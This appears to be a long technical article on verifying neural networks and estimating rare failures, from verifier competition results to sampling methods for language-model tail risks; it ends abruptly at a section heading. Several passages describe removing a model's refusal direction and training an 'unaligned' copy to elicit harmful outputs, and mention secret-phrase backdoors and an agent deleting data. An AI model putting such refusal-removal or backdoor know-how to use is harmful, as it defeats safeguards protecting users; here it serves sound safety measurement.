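### SobolBox and answers without proof

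SobolBox, a tool from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, competes against the exact verifiers without using a network's weights. It runs the network on points from a Sobol sequence, which fill the input box more evenly than random points, then uses local optimisation to push the most extreme outputs further. If a point violates the property, SobolBox returns "violated". If the range of outputs it found excludes a violation, it returns "holds", even though the true range may be wider.

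SobolBox did well on some benchmarks in 2025. It gave 161 correct answers and one wrong one on ACAS Xu, and it solved all 32 TLL tasks, of which nnenum solved only 18. Across the main part of the competition, however, 55 of its answers were wrong or reported a violation without a valid counterexample. Of these, 33 were on the networks built from logic formulas and 21 were on the sentence classifiers.

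The organisers then repeated the scoring, this time accepting counterexamples that missed the property's exact limits by up to 10⁻⁶, and SobolBox's error count rose to 437. The 382 additional errors are all "holds" answers for sentence classifiers. Because the counterexamples to these answers counted only with the tolerance, it is unclear whether the networks have an exact violation.

Under strict scoring, SobolBox received points for 795 "holds" answers and α,β-CROWN for 647 violations. There were only 1,080 sentence tasks, so the two tools earned points for contradictory answers on at least 362 of them.

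None of these errors is a failure of Hoeffding's inequality, because SobolBox did not use it. The inequality requires independent samples, but points in a Sobol sequence are not independent, and the optimisation picks further points based on earlier results. Even independent samples would have justified only an upper limit on the share of the box that violates the property, not the answer "holds".

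In 2026 SobolBox gave only two incorrect answers. It had also become more conservative, with 204 correct "holds" answers, down from 1,122. Under the new rules, a borderline counterexample also no longer counted against a tool that had answered "holds".

### How certain is a proof?

Tools that compute proofs also make mistakes. Every task in the 2025 version of SoundnessBench has a violation, but NeuralSAT wrongly answered "holds" on 12 of the 50 tasks and CORA on 18. In 2026, NeuralSAT had 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, nnenum had 58, and α,β-CROWN had one. Vibecheck, the tool written with AI, and four others had none.

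A new tool called Agate had 955 errors, partly because a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples. A corrupted counterexample is easy to catch, but a wrong "holds" result is detected only if another tool finds a violation, so the true number of errors may be higher.

α,β-CROWN made one error in 3,165 answers, a low but not negligible rate. If the tasks were a random sample of future uses, which they are not, the 99% Clopper–Pearson interval for the error rate would extend up to 0.23%.

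Some "holds" answers in the competition are not meant as proofs. For large networks, the tool NNV can use conformal prediction, a statistical method that gives only a probabilistic guarantee. In 2025, probably using this method, it answered "holds" on 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 tasks and found no violations, while α,β-CROWN found 29. NNV came first on that benchmark under strict scoring, but with the tolerance, 19 of its answers counted as wrong and its score fell to zero.

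Rounding can also put results in doubt. In 2025 the organisers found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. For 2026 they required the counterexample's input to lie exactly within the permitted set, and they checked its output in one fixed software environment. If the output missed a violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still received full points, but its answer could not be used to penalise other tools.

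Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the scoring reproducible but does not settle the borderline cases, because the reference run also rounds. PyRAT partly addresses this by allowing for rounding errors in its bounds when it runs on an ordinary processor.

Users would not have to trust a verifier's code if the verifier produced a proof that a much simpler program could check. For a ReLU network, such a proof can list all the cases of the search and give, for each one, multipliers that combine its inequalities into a contradiction. The checker then only has to confirm that the cases cover every input and that the sums are correct. Researchers have built verifiers that produce proofs, and the competition's organisers want to make such proofs compulsory for "holds" answers in the long term. But a proof can be as long as the search that produced it, and checking it does not show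 that the property was the right one to verify.

### Transformers

For a ReLU network, a finite number of splits is always enough to make the problem linear. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, also use the softmax function, which is curved, so no finite number of splits makes the linear bounds on softmax exact. A verifier can still prove properties of a transformer, but it may never decide a borderline case.

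The two transformers in the ViT benchmark have two and three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. The α,β-CROWN team deliberately kept them small and replaced the standard layer normalisation with batch normalisation. The networks label only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The 200 tasks in 2025 allowed changes of up to 1/255 per pixel. α,β-CROWN proved 125 of them, PyRAT 83 and NeuralSAT 67. The cGAN benchmark includes image generators with transformer parts, and its networks have up to 68 million parameters. α,β-CROWN solved all 21 of its tasks, but these networks have only five inputs.

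Open-weight language models passed a trillion parameters in 2025, more than ten million times as many as the ViT networks have. The input set is an even bigger obstacle. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. Most of the competition's vision tasks are feasible because they cover only small boxes around single images, and a claim about every prompt can't be restricted in that way.

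The safeNLP benchmark is the closest the competition comes to language. Its classifiers take 30 numbers that a separate language model, Sentence-BERT, derives from a sentence, and detect, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. Each task is to check whether the label is correct throughout a box that contains the numbers for several rewordings of one sentence. In 2025 α,β-CROWN proved this for 433 of the 1,080 boxes and found violations in the other 647. The proofs cover the small classifier but not Sentence-BERT, and a new rewording may fall outside the box.

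## How rare a failure can testing rule out?

Showing with 99% confidence that p is below a small threshold θ takes about 4.6/θ random tests without a failure, because (1 − θ)ⁿ has to fall to 0.01 and ln(100) ≈ 4.6. A threshold a thousand times lower therefore takes a thousand times as many tests:

| Threshold θ | Tests without a failure | Time at one test per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 4,603 | 77 minutes |
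| 10⁻⁶ | 4.6 million | 53 days |
| 10⁻⁹ | 4.6 billion | 146 years |

Running tests in parallel shortens the time but doesn't reduce their number. A system's failure rate also has to be far below the threshold for it to have a good chance of passing. If the true p is 10⁻⁷, there is still a 37% chance of at least one failure in the 4.6 million tests for θ = 10⁻⁶. Deciding before testing to allow one failure raises the chance of passing from 63% to 86%, but it takes 6.6 million tests.

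These thresholds are realistic for a widely used product. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that language models receive billions of queries every day. At a billion queries a day, p = 10⁻⁹ means one failure a day on average. Limiting failures to one a year would require p below 2.7 × 10⁻¹², and showing this would take 1.7 trillion clean tests, or 4.6 years of the service's traffic. At any scale, showing that failures occur less than once in some period on average takes 4.6 such periods of failure-free use.

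As with the secret string, choosing test inputs more cleverly hardly helps if the tester knows nothing about where the failures are. The tester can reduce the number of tests needed only by using other knowledge.

### The argument from aircraft software

Engineers faced this problem decades ago with computers that fly aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a requirement of at most one failure in 10⁹ ten-hour flights. At that rate, a single test computer would run for more than a million years on average before it failed. With 10,000 computers running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

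They also considered building a reliable system from several less reliable programs. If two separately written programs each fail on one input in 100,000 and their failures are independent, both fail on only one input in 10¹⁰. But experiments had shown that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Measuring how often they fail together would take as many tests as measuring one program of the required reliability. The same objection applies to multiplying a language model's failure rate by the miss rate of a filter that checks its outputs.

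Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which can give the probability that this particular system will fail. The calculation needs a prior, a distribution that describes what the tester believed about p before the tests. If every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely, the probability that m further tests are clean after n clean ones is

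(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

After a million clean tests, the chance of another million without a failure is about 50%, and the chance of another billion is about 0.1%.

A better prior can improve these odds. Suppose a proof, a very simple design or a long record with similar systems justifies a 90% probability that the system has no faults, and the engineer makes the worst-case assumption about p if it does have faults. After a million clean tests, the chance that the next million are also clean is at least 97.4%. Strigini, Littlewood and others later developed this approach under the name conservative Bayesian inference.

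But for the next billion uses, the same calculation gives only 90.1%. The tests have raised the engineer's confidence by a tenth of a percentage point, and the rest comes from the prior. To be 99.9% sure of a billion uses, the engineer would have to be almost that sure before the first test. The prior evidence must also apply to the exact system in use and not come from the same tests. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such strong evidence was available for complex software. For a small neural network, a verifier's proof could provide some of that evidence.

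### Importance sampling

Importance sampling uses knowledge of where failures are likely to be. The tester draws inputs from another distribution Q, called the proposal, under which failures are more common, and then corrects for the change. If D(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of input x under the two distributions, then

p = Σ D(x)·ψ(x) = Σ Q(x)·[D(x)/Q(x)]·ψ(x),

so p is also the average of w(x)·ψ(x) over inputs drawn from Q, where w(x) = D(x)/Q(x) is the weight of the input. The estimate from n draws is

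p̂ = [w(x₁)·ψ(x₁) + … + w(xₙ)·ψ(xₙ)]/n.

For continuous inputs, densities replace probabilities and integrals replace sums.

Take the two-input network with output |x₁ − x₂|, draw its inputs uniformly from the unit square, and require the output to be at most 0.999. The violations fill two tiny triangles in opposite corners, and p is one in a million. A tester who suspects these corners can draw half of the inputs from a square with sides of 0.01 in one corner and half from a matching square in the other. This makes points in the two squares 5,000 times as likely as before, so each violation gets a weight of 1/5,000. About 0.5% of the draws are violations, which gives

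p̂ = 0.005/5,000 = 10⁻⁶.

With 10,000 draws, the tester sees about 50 violations and the typical error is 14%. Plain testing would need about 50 million draws for the same precision.

Suppose the tester knows about only one of the corners and draws every input from there. The estimate is half the true value, and its apparent error is still 14%. The formula is correct only if Q can produce every violation that D can. Testers usually guard against this problem by drawing some inputs, for example 1%, from D. This makes the estimate correct on average over many runs, but only about one run in 20,000 finds a violation in the other corner. That violation has a weight of 100 and raises the estimate to about 0.01, which is 10,000 times too high. All the other runs give a stable estimate of about half the true value.

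Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula for the estimate's variance relative to p²:

(1/n)·[(1 − r)/r + χ²/r].

Here r is the share of draws from Q that are violations, and χ² measures how unevenly Q makes different violations more common. If Q makes every violation more likely by the same factor, χ² is 0. In the example with the forgotten corner, χ² is very large, and the true standard error is about 70 times p. A tester who estimates the error from the draws will almost always miss this, because Q rarely produces the violations that cause it. Importance sampling can therefore give an underestimate that looks precise. A guaranteed upper limit would have to cover the failures that Q misses, and without further knowledge, ruling those out again takes about 4.6/θ draws from D.

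### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting does not require the tester to know where the failures are. It needs a score s(x) that rises as an input gets closer to a failure, and it writes one small probability as a product of larger ones:

Pr[s ≥ τ] = Pr[s ≥ L₁] · Pr[s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁] · … · Pr[s ≥ τ given s ≥ L_last].

In the example, the score can be the network's output. The tester draws 1,000 points from the square, keeps the 100 with the highest outputs, and uses the lowest output among them as the first threshold. The tester then takes short random walks from these 100 points to bring the number back to 1,000, rejecting any step that takes the output below the threshold. As the tester repeats this process, the thresholds rise through about 0.68, 0.9, 0.97, 0.99 and 0.997, and each reduces the remaining probability to a tenth. About a tenth of the final points exceed 0.999, so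 the estimated probability of a violation is 0.1⁶ = 10⁻⁶. This takes 5,500 runs of the network, and the same number of plain tests would find no violation 99.5% of the time. Webb and colleagues used this method, called multilevel splitting, in their 2018 work on image classifiers.

The method depends on a score that guides the walks toward failures. The 100-bit network outputs 0 for every string except the secret one, so its output can't guide them. A misleading score can also hide failures. Suppose a network has two failure regions, and the score rises gradually toward the first but is low and flat around the second, which is very small. The first threshold discards the points around the second region, and short walks from the remaining points never get back there. The estimate then leaves out the second region, and repeated runs give similar estimates because they all miss it.

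### Rare tokens in small models

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) asked how often a random input makes a model output a particular next token. They tested transformers with one, two and four layers on eight input distributions, such as random hexadecimal strings and random English words. The models always output the token with the highest score, so only the input was random.

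Wu and Hilton first ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each distribution to measure the true probability of each output token. They then selected up to 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and gave each estimation method about 65,000 runs of the model. Plain testing with that budget would usually miss any given one of these tokens.

One importance-sampling method raises the probability of each input token separately, according to how much it tends to increase the target's score. Another takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can also find combinations of tokens that work together. A third method, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), doesn't search for inputs. It splits the model's internal activations into two parts and recombines them as if they were independent, which turns n samples into n² artificial ones. The table converts their average squared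 errors into typical factors by which the estimates were off:

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 12.7 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
| QLD | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

So the best method on the four-layer model was typically wrong by a factor of about five. That figure makes the method look more accurate than it is, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Without this step, many estimates would have been zero.

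Both importance-sampling methods need to find inputs that produce the target. Wu and Hilton describe a model for which this is infeasible. It outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody can feasibly reverse. The probability of a given hash is still easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. In *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from their work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), they also acknowledge that a filter could block a dangerous token. More realistic failures involve long outputs or a series of actions.

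### Which error is worse?

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, criticise the adjustment because nobody would know the true probabilities in real use. Wu and Hilton needed it because their main measure of error becomes infinite when an estimate is zero. If the true probability is q and the estimate is p̂, that measure is

q/p̂ − ln(q/p̂) − 1.

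An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, while one ten times too high scores 1.4. Parulekar and Liu replace this measure with

∫ (t − q)·(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p̂,

where ε is a tiny constant, unrelated to the error tolerance, that keeps the result finite at p̂ = 0. The exponent α sets the relative cost of the two kinds of error. At α = 1.5, overestimates and underestimates by the same factor cost about the same, and larger values make underestimates more costly. The measure is "proper", which means that nobody can improve their expected score by reporting something other than their honest estimate.

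Parulekar and Liu also adapted multilevel splitting to a model's internal activations and tested it on Wu and Hilton's benchmark. At α = 1.5, their method had the lowest error on the one-layer and four-layer models and about the same error as QLD on the two-layer model. At α = 2, QLD did better on all three models because it tends to overestimate. So the best method depends on whether missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm.

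Parulekar and Liu's method samples from a distribution fitted to the activations, which may assign too little probability to extreme values or produce activations that no real text could cause. They therefore describe its results as diagnostic evidence rather than certified bounds. The reference values are also uncertain, because a token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives its measured probability a standard error of 48%.

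### Asking the same question 10,000 times

A chatbot usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same question can get a safe answer many times and a harmful one later. Angell and colleagues measured this effect in five safety-trained models, using 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

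To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model to use as the proposal. They found a direction in the model's activations associated with refusing requests and partly removed it while the model ran. If the unsafe version writes only the first few tokens and the original model writes the rest, the importance weights depend only on those first tokens. They used a small trial to pick the settings that should give the most stable estimates.

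The estimates broadly matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability near 10⁻⁴, whereas 500 plain samples would include no harmful answer 95% of the time. The comparison can't confirm estimates much smaller than 10⁻⁴, because it used only 10,000 plain samples and left out requests for which those samples included no harmful answer.

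The estimate also depends heavily on how the question is worded. For one question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹². After an ordinary rewording, it was 1.5 × 10⁻³, about 300 million times higher. Even if the first number is inaccurate, a low estimate for one wording is weak evidence of a low failure rate for another. All the estimates also depend on another language model that judges the answers. If the judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, that error alone can produce an apparent failure rate of 10⁻⁴.

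### Training a model to fail

Activation steering needs examples of the behaviour, which are hard to obtain if the behaviour occurs once in a billion answers. Yang and colleagues instead train a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often and use this copy as the proposal. They train it on a substitute signal, such as the average log-probability of a chosen token, which is informative even when the event never occurs. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original at every token and becomes stronger when the importance weights start to vary too much.

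They tested this method, called iterative unalignment, on 319 events with GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). In most of these events, a particular token appears somewhere in a short text. The probability of such an event can be calculated accurately by adding the probabilities that the token first appears at each position. This gave reliable reference values down to 10⁻⁹, where plain sampling would need about 10¹¹ texts for a relative standard error of 10%.

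For GPT-2 texts of 50 tokens and events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the method typically needed 1,103 samples to estimate the probability within a factor of ten in 95% of runs, while plain sampling needed 92 million. Training the copy took another 38,400 texts for each event, but the method still used about 950 times less computing power in total.

The advantage was smaller for more complicated events. When three tokens had to appear in a given order, the method used 35 times less total computation than plain sampling for an event with probability 1.25 × 10⁻⁶. For a similar event with probability 0.26%, training made the method use about 59 times as much computation as plain sampling.

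These tests show that importance sampling can work for events as rare as one in a billion when the training signal closely matches the event. A failure such as an AI agent deleting important data has no obvious signal like this. If the signal covers only one way of deleting data, the copy may learn that way and rarely produce the others. Yang and colleagues warn that the observed weights can then look stable even though the estimate leaves out a large part of the risk.

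### Long answers from commercial models

The methods above need access to a model's weights or activations, which commercial developers usually keep private. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a tool that needs only prompts and responses. RareTrap draws 200 random numbers and uses the token representations of a small open model to turn them into a prompt of about 40 tokens. It scores each response by its length and counts a response of at least 20,000 tokens as a failure. It then uses multilevel splitting to move the random numbers towards prompts that produce longer responses.

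RareTrap estimated a failure probability of 1.3% for GPT-5.4 from 1,900 responses, and 0.034% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort from 3,700 responses. Splitting was hardly necessary for GPT-5.4, since 1,900 plain tests would find about 25 failures on average, whereas 3,700 plain tests of Claude would find only about one. Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with plain sampling in four settings on open models, and the average estimates agreed within the statistical uncertainty. They make no claim about RareTrap's accuracy for much rarer failures.

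The prompts are not typical user questions, and replacing the small model that generates them changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the results as a way to compare models on the same artificial prompts, not as failure rates in ordinary use.

### Forecasting from a small test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small set of queries to a much larger one. For each test query, they estimate the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour. They then study how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests a simple pattern for many distributions. If Q_max is the probability for the worst of n queries, then

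−ln Q_max ≈ C·n^(−b),

where C and b are constants fitted to the most dangerous test queries.

For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries produces the behaviour with probability e⁻²⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and the worst of 10,000 with probability e⁻¹⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻⁵. The exponent halves with each hundredfold increase in queries, so the forecast for the worst of a million is e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. A behaviour too rare to see in a small test can therefore become likely for some queries in deployment. Jones and colleagues reported useful forecasts for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, including for help with dangerous chemistry.

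The forecast assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that the pattern continues beyond the data. It also requires accurate probabilities for individual queries. Angell and colleagues note that Jones and colleagues used the probability of one fixed harmful text as a substitute, because sampling took too much computation. That substitute leaves out the probability of every other harmful answer.

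Angell and colleagues used their own estimates to make a similar forecast. They generated 25 rewordings for each of 309 harmful requests, randomly assigned 30% of the results to a test set, and predicted the highest risks in the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the larger set was only 2.3 times the size of the test set, and rewordings of the same request could appear in both. Predicting risk in a deployment with a million times as many queries relies much more heavily on the fitted curve. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a secret phrase, and no test query contains it, the curve won't reflect that risk.

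## Can knowledge of the weights do better than either method?

Random testing does not use a network's weights, while exact verification uses them to account for every input. Researchers have also tried less exhaustive ways of using the weights. Some proved what they could about parts of the input set and added up the probabilities, some used an understanding of the network to shorten a proof, and some calculated the network's average behaviour without running it. The proofs give guaranteed limits, but the calculation gives only an estimate.

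### Adding up the pieces

An exact verifier that splits the input set has no answer while a single piece remains undecided. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, use the same kind of search to put limits on p, so undecided pieces only make the answer less precise. Their algorithm, PV, starts with one box that contains every input and repeats four steps:

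1. Take the undecided boxes with the highest probability under D.
2. Compute lower and upper bounds on the network's output over each box.
3. If the bounds prove that the property holds everywhere in a box, or fails everywhere in it, record the box's probability.
4. Otherwise, cut the box in two and put both halves back on the list.

If S is the total probability of the boxes proved safe, and V that of the boxes that contain only violations, then

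V ≤ p ≤ 1 − S.

Take the small network with output |x₁ − x₂| and the property y ≤ 0.9, for which p is 1% under the uniform distribution. Suppose we cut each undecided square into four and use interval arithmetic for the bounds:

| Side of the smallest squares | Squares checked so far | Lower limit on p | Upper limit on p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 21 | 0 | 12.5% |
| 1/8 | 29 | 0 | 3.1% |
| 1/16 | 37 | 0 | 2.3% |
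| 1/32 | 61 | 0.59% | 1.95% |
| 1/64 | 117 | 0.73% | 1.37% |

These limits are certain because no step involves chance. After 117 squares, the limits are 0.64 percentage points apart. By comparison, applying Hoeffding's inequality to 26,492 random tests gives an interval two percentage points wide at 99% confidence.

The advantage is larger for rare violations. If the output is allowed to reach 0.999, p is one in a million, and 77 squares are enough to prove that p is at most 7.6 in a million. Testing needs about 600,000 tests without a violation to show this with 99% confidence. In this example, every eight additional squares reduce the upper limit to a quarter of its previous value, until the squares are about as small as the violating corners. The number of squares therefore grows with the logarithm of 1/p, while the number of tests grows with 1/p.

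The method scales poorly with the number of input variables. The boundary between safe inputs and violations passes through most of the undecided boxes. Halving the sides of these boxes roughly doubles their number with two input variables, but multiplies it by about 2⁹, or 512, with ten. Since exact counting is #P-complete, no way of choosing the cuts is likely to avoid such growth on every network.

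In a robustness study of ACAS Xu, PV took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool, SpaceScanner. PV can also combine several probabilities, for example to prove that a hiring network accepts disadvantaged applicants at least 80% as often as others. It requires a distribution D with a formula for the probability of any box of inputs. Boetius and colleagues did not account for rounding errors when adding these probabilities.

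### Choosing where to cut

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses random samples to find better cuts. The method runs the network on points from an undecided box and favours those whose outputs are near the boundary between meeting and violating the property. It then fits a regression tree, which cuts the box so that safe points and violations tend to fall into different pieces. A bound calculation called CROWN tries to prove each piece safe or unsafe, and a formula gives the piece's probability when D is Gaussian. An unlucky sample can lead to poor cuts, but it can't make the limits wrong.

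They compared the method with ProbStar, which traces the linear regions of a ReLU network. The gap in the table is the distance between the upper and lower limits, in percentage points:

| System | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Gap and time, new method | Gap and time, ProbStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 9 networks | 5 | 300 | 1.5 to 7.6 points, 47 to 386 s | 4.6 to 12.0 points, 145 to 747 s |
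| Rocket landing, 4 tasks | 9 | 100 | 7.9 to 65.2 points, 13 to 34 s | 35.7 to 83.2 points, 117 to 225 s |

A basic search that always halves the longest side did not finish within two hours on any of the nine ACAS Xu networks. The rocket results are less precise partly because both methods ignored pieces with a probability below one in a thousand. On the hardest task, more than 600 such pieces remained undecided.

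As with CountingProVe, random testing is the better choice for probabilities of this size. About 107,000 tests, which take seconds, estimate p to within one percentage point with a one-in-a-billion risk of error. The certainty of a proof is worth the extra computation mainly when the undecided region can be made so small that testing could not reach the same threshold.

### Splitting neurons instead of inputs

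Splitting the input set is infeasible for images, so *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits the unstable neurons instead, as most exact verifiers do. For each branch, it uses linear bounds on the network to compute lower and upper limits on the probability that an input falls in that branch and satisfies the property. The algorithm sums the lower and upper limits separately over all branches, then splits the branch with the largest gap between its two limits.

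In the two-neuron network, only the two branches with exactly one neuron on have positive probability. In each, the inputs with y ≤ 0.9 fill an area of 0.495. The total is 0.99, so p is exactly 1%, a value that the squares only approach.

Wang and Tsiotras added Gaussian noise to an input and asked whether the network satisfies the property with probability at least 95%. Each task had a time limit of 120 seconds. The table shows the better of their two rules for choosing neurons, and the average times include the tasks that timed out:

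| Networks | Inputs | Solved by PV | Solved by BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92%, 15 s | 48%, 64 s |
| safeNLP sentence classifiers | 30 | 42%, 74 s | 99.8%, 1 s |
| Digit classifier with 10 hidden layers of 1,024 neurons | 784 | 7%, 112 s | 57%, 65 s |
| CORA image classifiers | 784–3,072 | 17%, 99 s | 59%, 61 s |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 3,072 | 7%, 112 s | 57%, 57 s |

Splitting inputs thus works better on ACAS Xu and splitting neurons on the rest.

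The limits in these experiments have sampling error, however. A branch is a region with many slanted sides, and computing its exact probability in hundreds of dimensions takes too long, so Wang and Tsiotras estimated each probability from 100,000 random points. They report confidence above 99.99% for more than 99.5% of the solved tasks, but their formula applies to a single check, and the program checks again after every split.

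Running the network on 100,000 noisy inputs would estimate the probability to within 0.7 percentage points at 99.99% confidence. That would answer most of these questions without any branches, except where the true probability is very close to 95%. The branch-based method would offer more than testing if it could calculate the branch probabilities exactly.

### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

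A network's accuracy is a probability too, and the simplest way to prove a lower limit on it is to run every possible input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found shorter proofs by first working out how the network does its task. They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, so checking them all is still feasible. The transformers' average accuracy is 99.92%.

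Each transformer has one attention head, the component that sets how much each number in the sequence contributes to the output. Gross and colleagues found that the head weights each number about 3.4 times as heavily as the next smaller one and copies the numbers in proportion to their weights. The largest number usually dominates the output, and the order of the sequence hardly matters.

With this explanation, a proof can check far fewer sequences. One proof checks only those with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. A theorem that holds for any weights extends the result to all other sequences. The theorem allows for the parts of the network that the explanation leaves out by assuming they have the worst possible effect.

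| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also simplify two of the network's matrices | 2²¹ | 61.0% |

The proof with three different numbers takes four million times fewer operations than checking every input and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowers the guarantee by 25 more points. Across 102 kinds of proof, Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs relied on more understanding of the network, and that more faithful explanations seemed to give tighter bounds.

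The shorter proof saves more work as the sequence gets longer. With ten numbers instead of four, there would be about 10¹⁸ inputs to check, while the shorter proof would take only about six times as much work, since its work grows roughly with the square of the length. But it shows only that the network is wrong on at most 4.7% of inputs, when the true figure is 0.08%, so it could not rule out a rare failure.

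The main obstacle to larger networks is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. Every explanation leaves a remainder that looks like noise. Suppose 10,000 unexplained terms each move the output up or down by 0.001. If the directions are unrelated, the terms mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about 0.1. A proof that can't show this cancellation has to allow for a sum of 10. In a network with many layers, the allowance from one layer also carries into the next, and the guaranteed accuracy soon falls to nothing.

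### Following a distribution through the network

An estimate, unlike a proof, may assume that such errors cancel. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) make this assumption to estimate a network's average output from its weights, without running it on any input. If the output is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the average is p. The work comes from ARC, as does Wu and Hilton's study of rare tokens.

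The simplest version follows means and variances from layer to layer. Take the small network again, but draw x₁ and x₂ independently from the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. The weighted sum z₁ = x₁ − x₂ then has mean 0 and variance 2. For a Gaussian z with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the output h = max(0, z) of a ReLU satisfies

E[h] = μ·Φ(μ/σ) + σ·φ(μ/σ),
E[h²] = (μ² + σ²)·Φ(μ/σ) + μσ·φ(μ/σ),

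where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is below t. With μ = 0 and σ = √2, the mean of h₁ is 0.564 and the mean of its square is 1, so its variance is 1 − 0.564² = 0.682. The same holds for h₂. The output y = h₁ + h₂ therefore has mean 1.128, which is exactly right.

Errors appear in the next layer. Suppose it contains the neuron max(0, y − 1), whose true average is 0.399. Its weighted sum has mean 0.128, but its variance depends on how h₁ and h₂ vary together. If we treat them as uncorrelated, the variance is 1.363 and the formula gives an average of 0.533. But when one is on, the other is off, so their covariance is −0.318. Including this reduces the variance to 0.727 and the estimate to 0.408. The remaining 2% error arises because y is never negative and so isn't Gaussian.

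To reduce such errors, Wu and colleagues track cumulants, a series of numbers that describe a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. All higher ones are zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far the activations are from Gaussian. In a wide random network, each weighted sum has many weakly related terms, which makes it nearly Gaussian, so the first few orders describe most of its distribution. Tracking cumulants up to order K gives a mean squared error that shrinks like 1/nᴷ as the width n grows.

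### When the calculation beats sampling

To reach a typical error of ε, sampling needs about 1/ε² runs of about n² each, or n²/ε² operations in total. Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm achieves a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε², which is n times faster.

The theorem applies to networks with a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions and independent Gaussian weights, in the limit of large width. The squared error ε² must be at most of order 1/n², but it must not shrink faster than every power of 1/n. At lower precision, sampling already takes little compute. ReLU is not a polynomial, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover ReLU networks, although Wu and colleagues expect they can extend it.

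They tested the algorithm on random ReLU networks anyway, using 17 billion samples per network to find the true averages. With four hidden layers of width 256, the best versions were more accurate than sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations, over budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they needed less than a hundredth of the operations. With two hidden layers the advantage was about a thousandfold, but with eight, tracking fourth-order cumulants was worse than sampling. The algorithm's error grows with depth, unlike that of sampling. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that the algorithm often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has optimised the code.

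The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that is 1 when the weighted sum exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. Using as much computation as 5,695 samples require, their algorithm estimated probabilities near two in a million with a relative error below 30%. Plain sampling with the same computation would usually produce no such event. The algorithm did better than every alternative they tried until the probabilities fell to about two in 100 million. Unlike importance sampling, it needed no examples of the event.

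### An estimate can miss the exception

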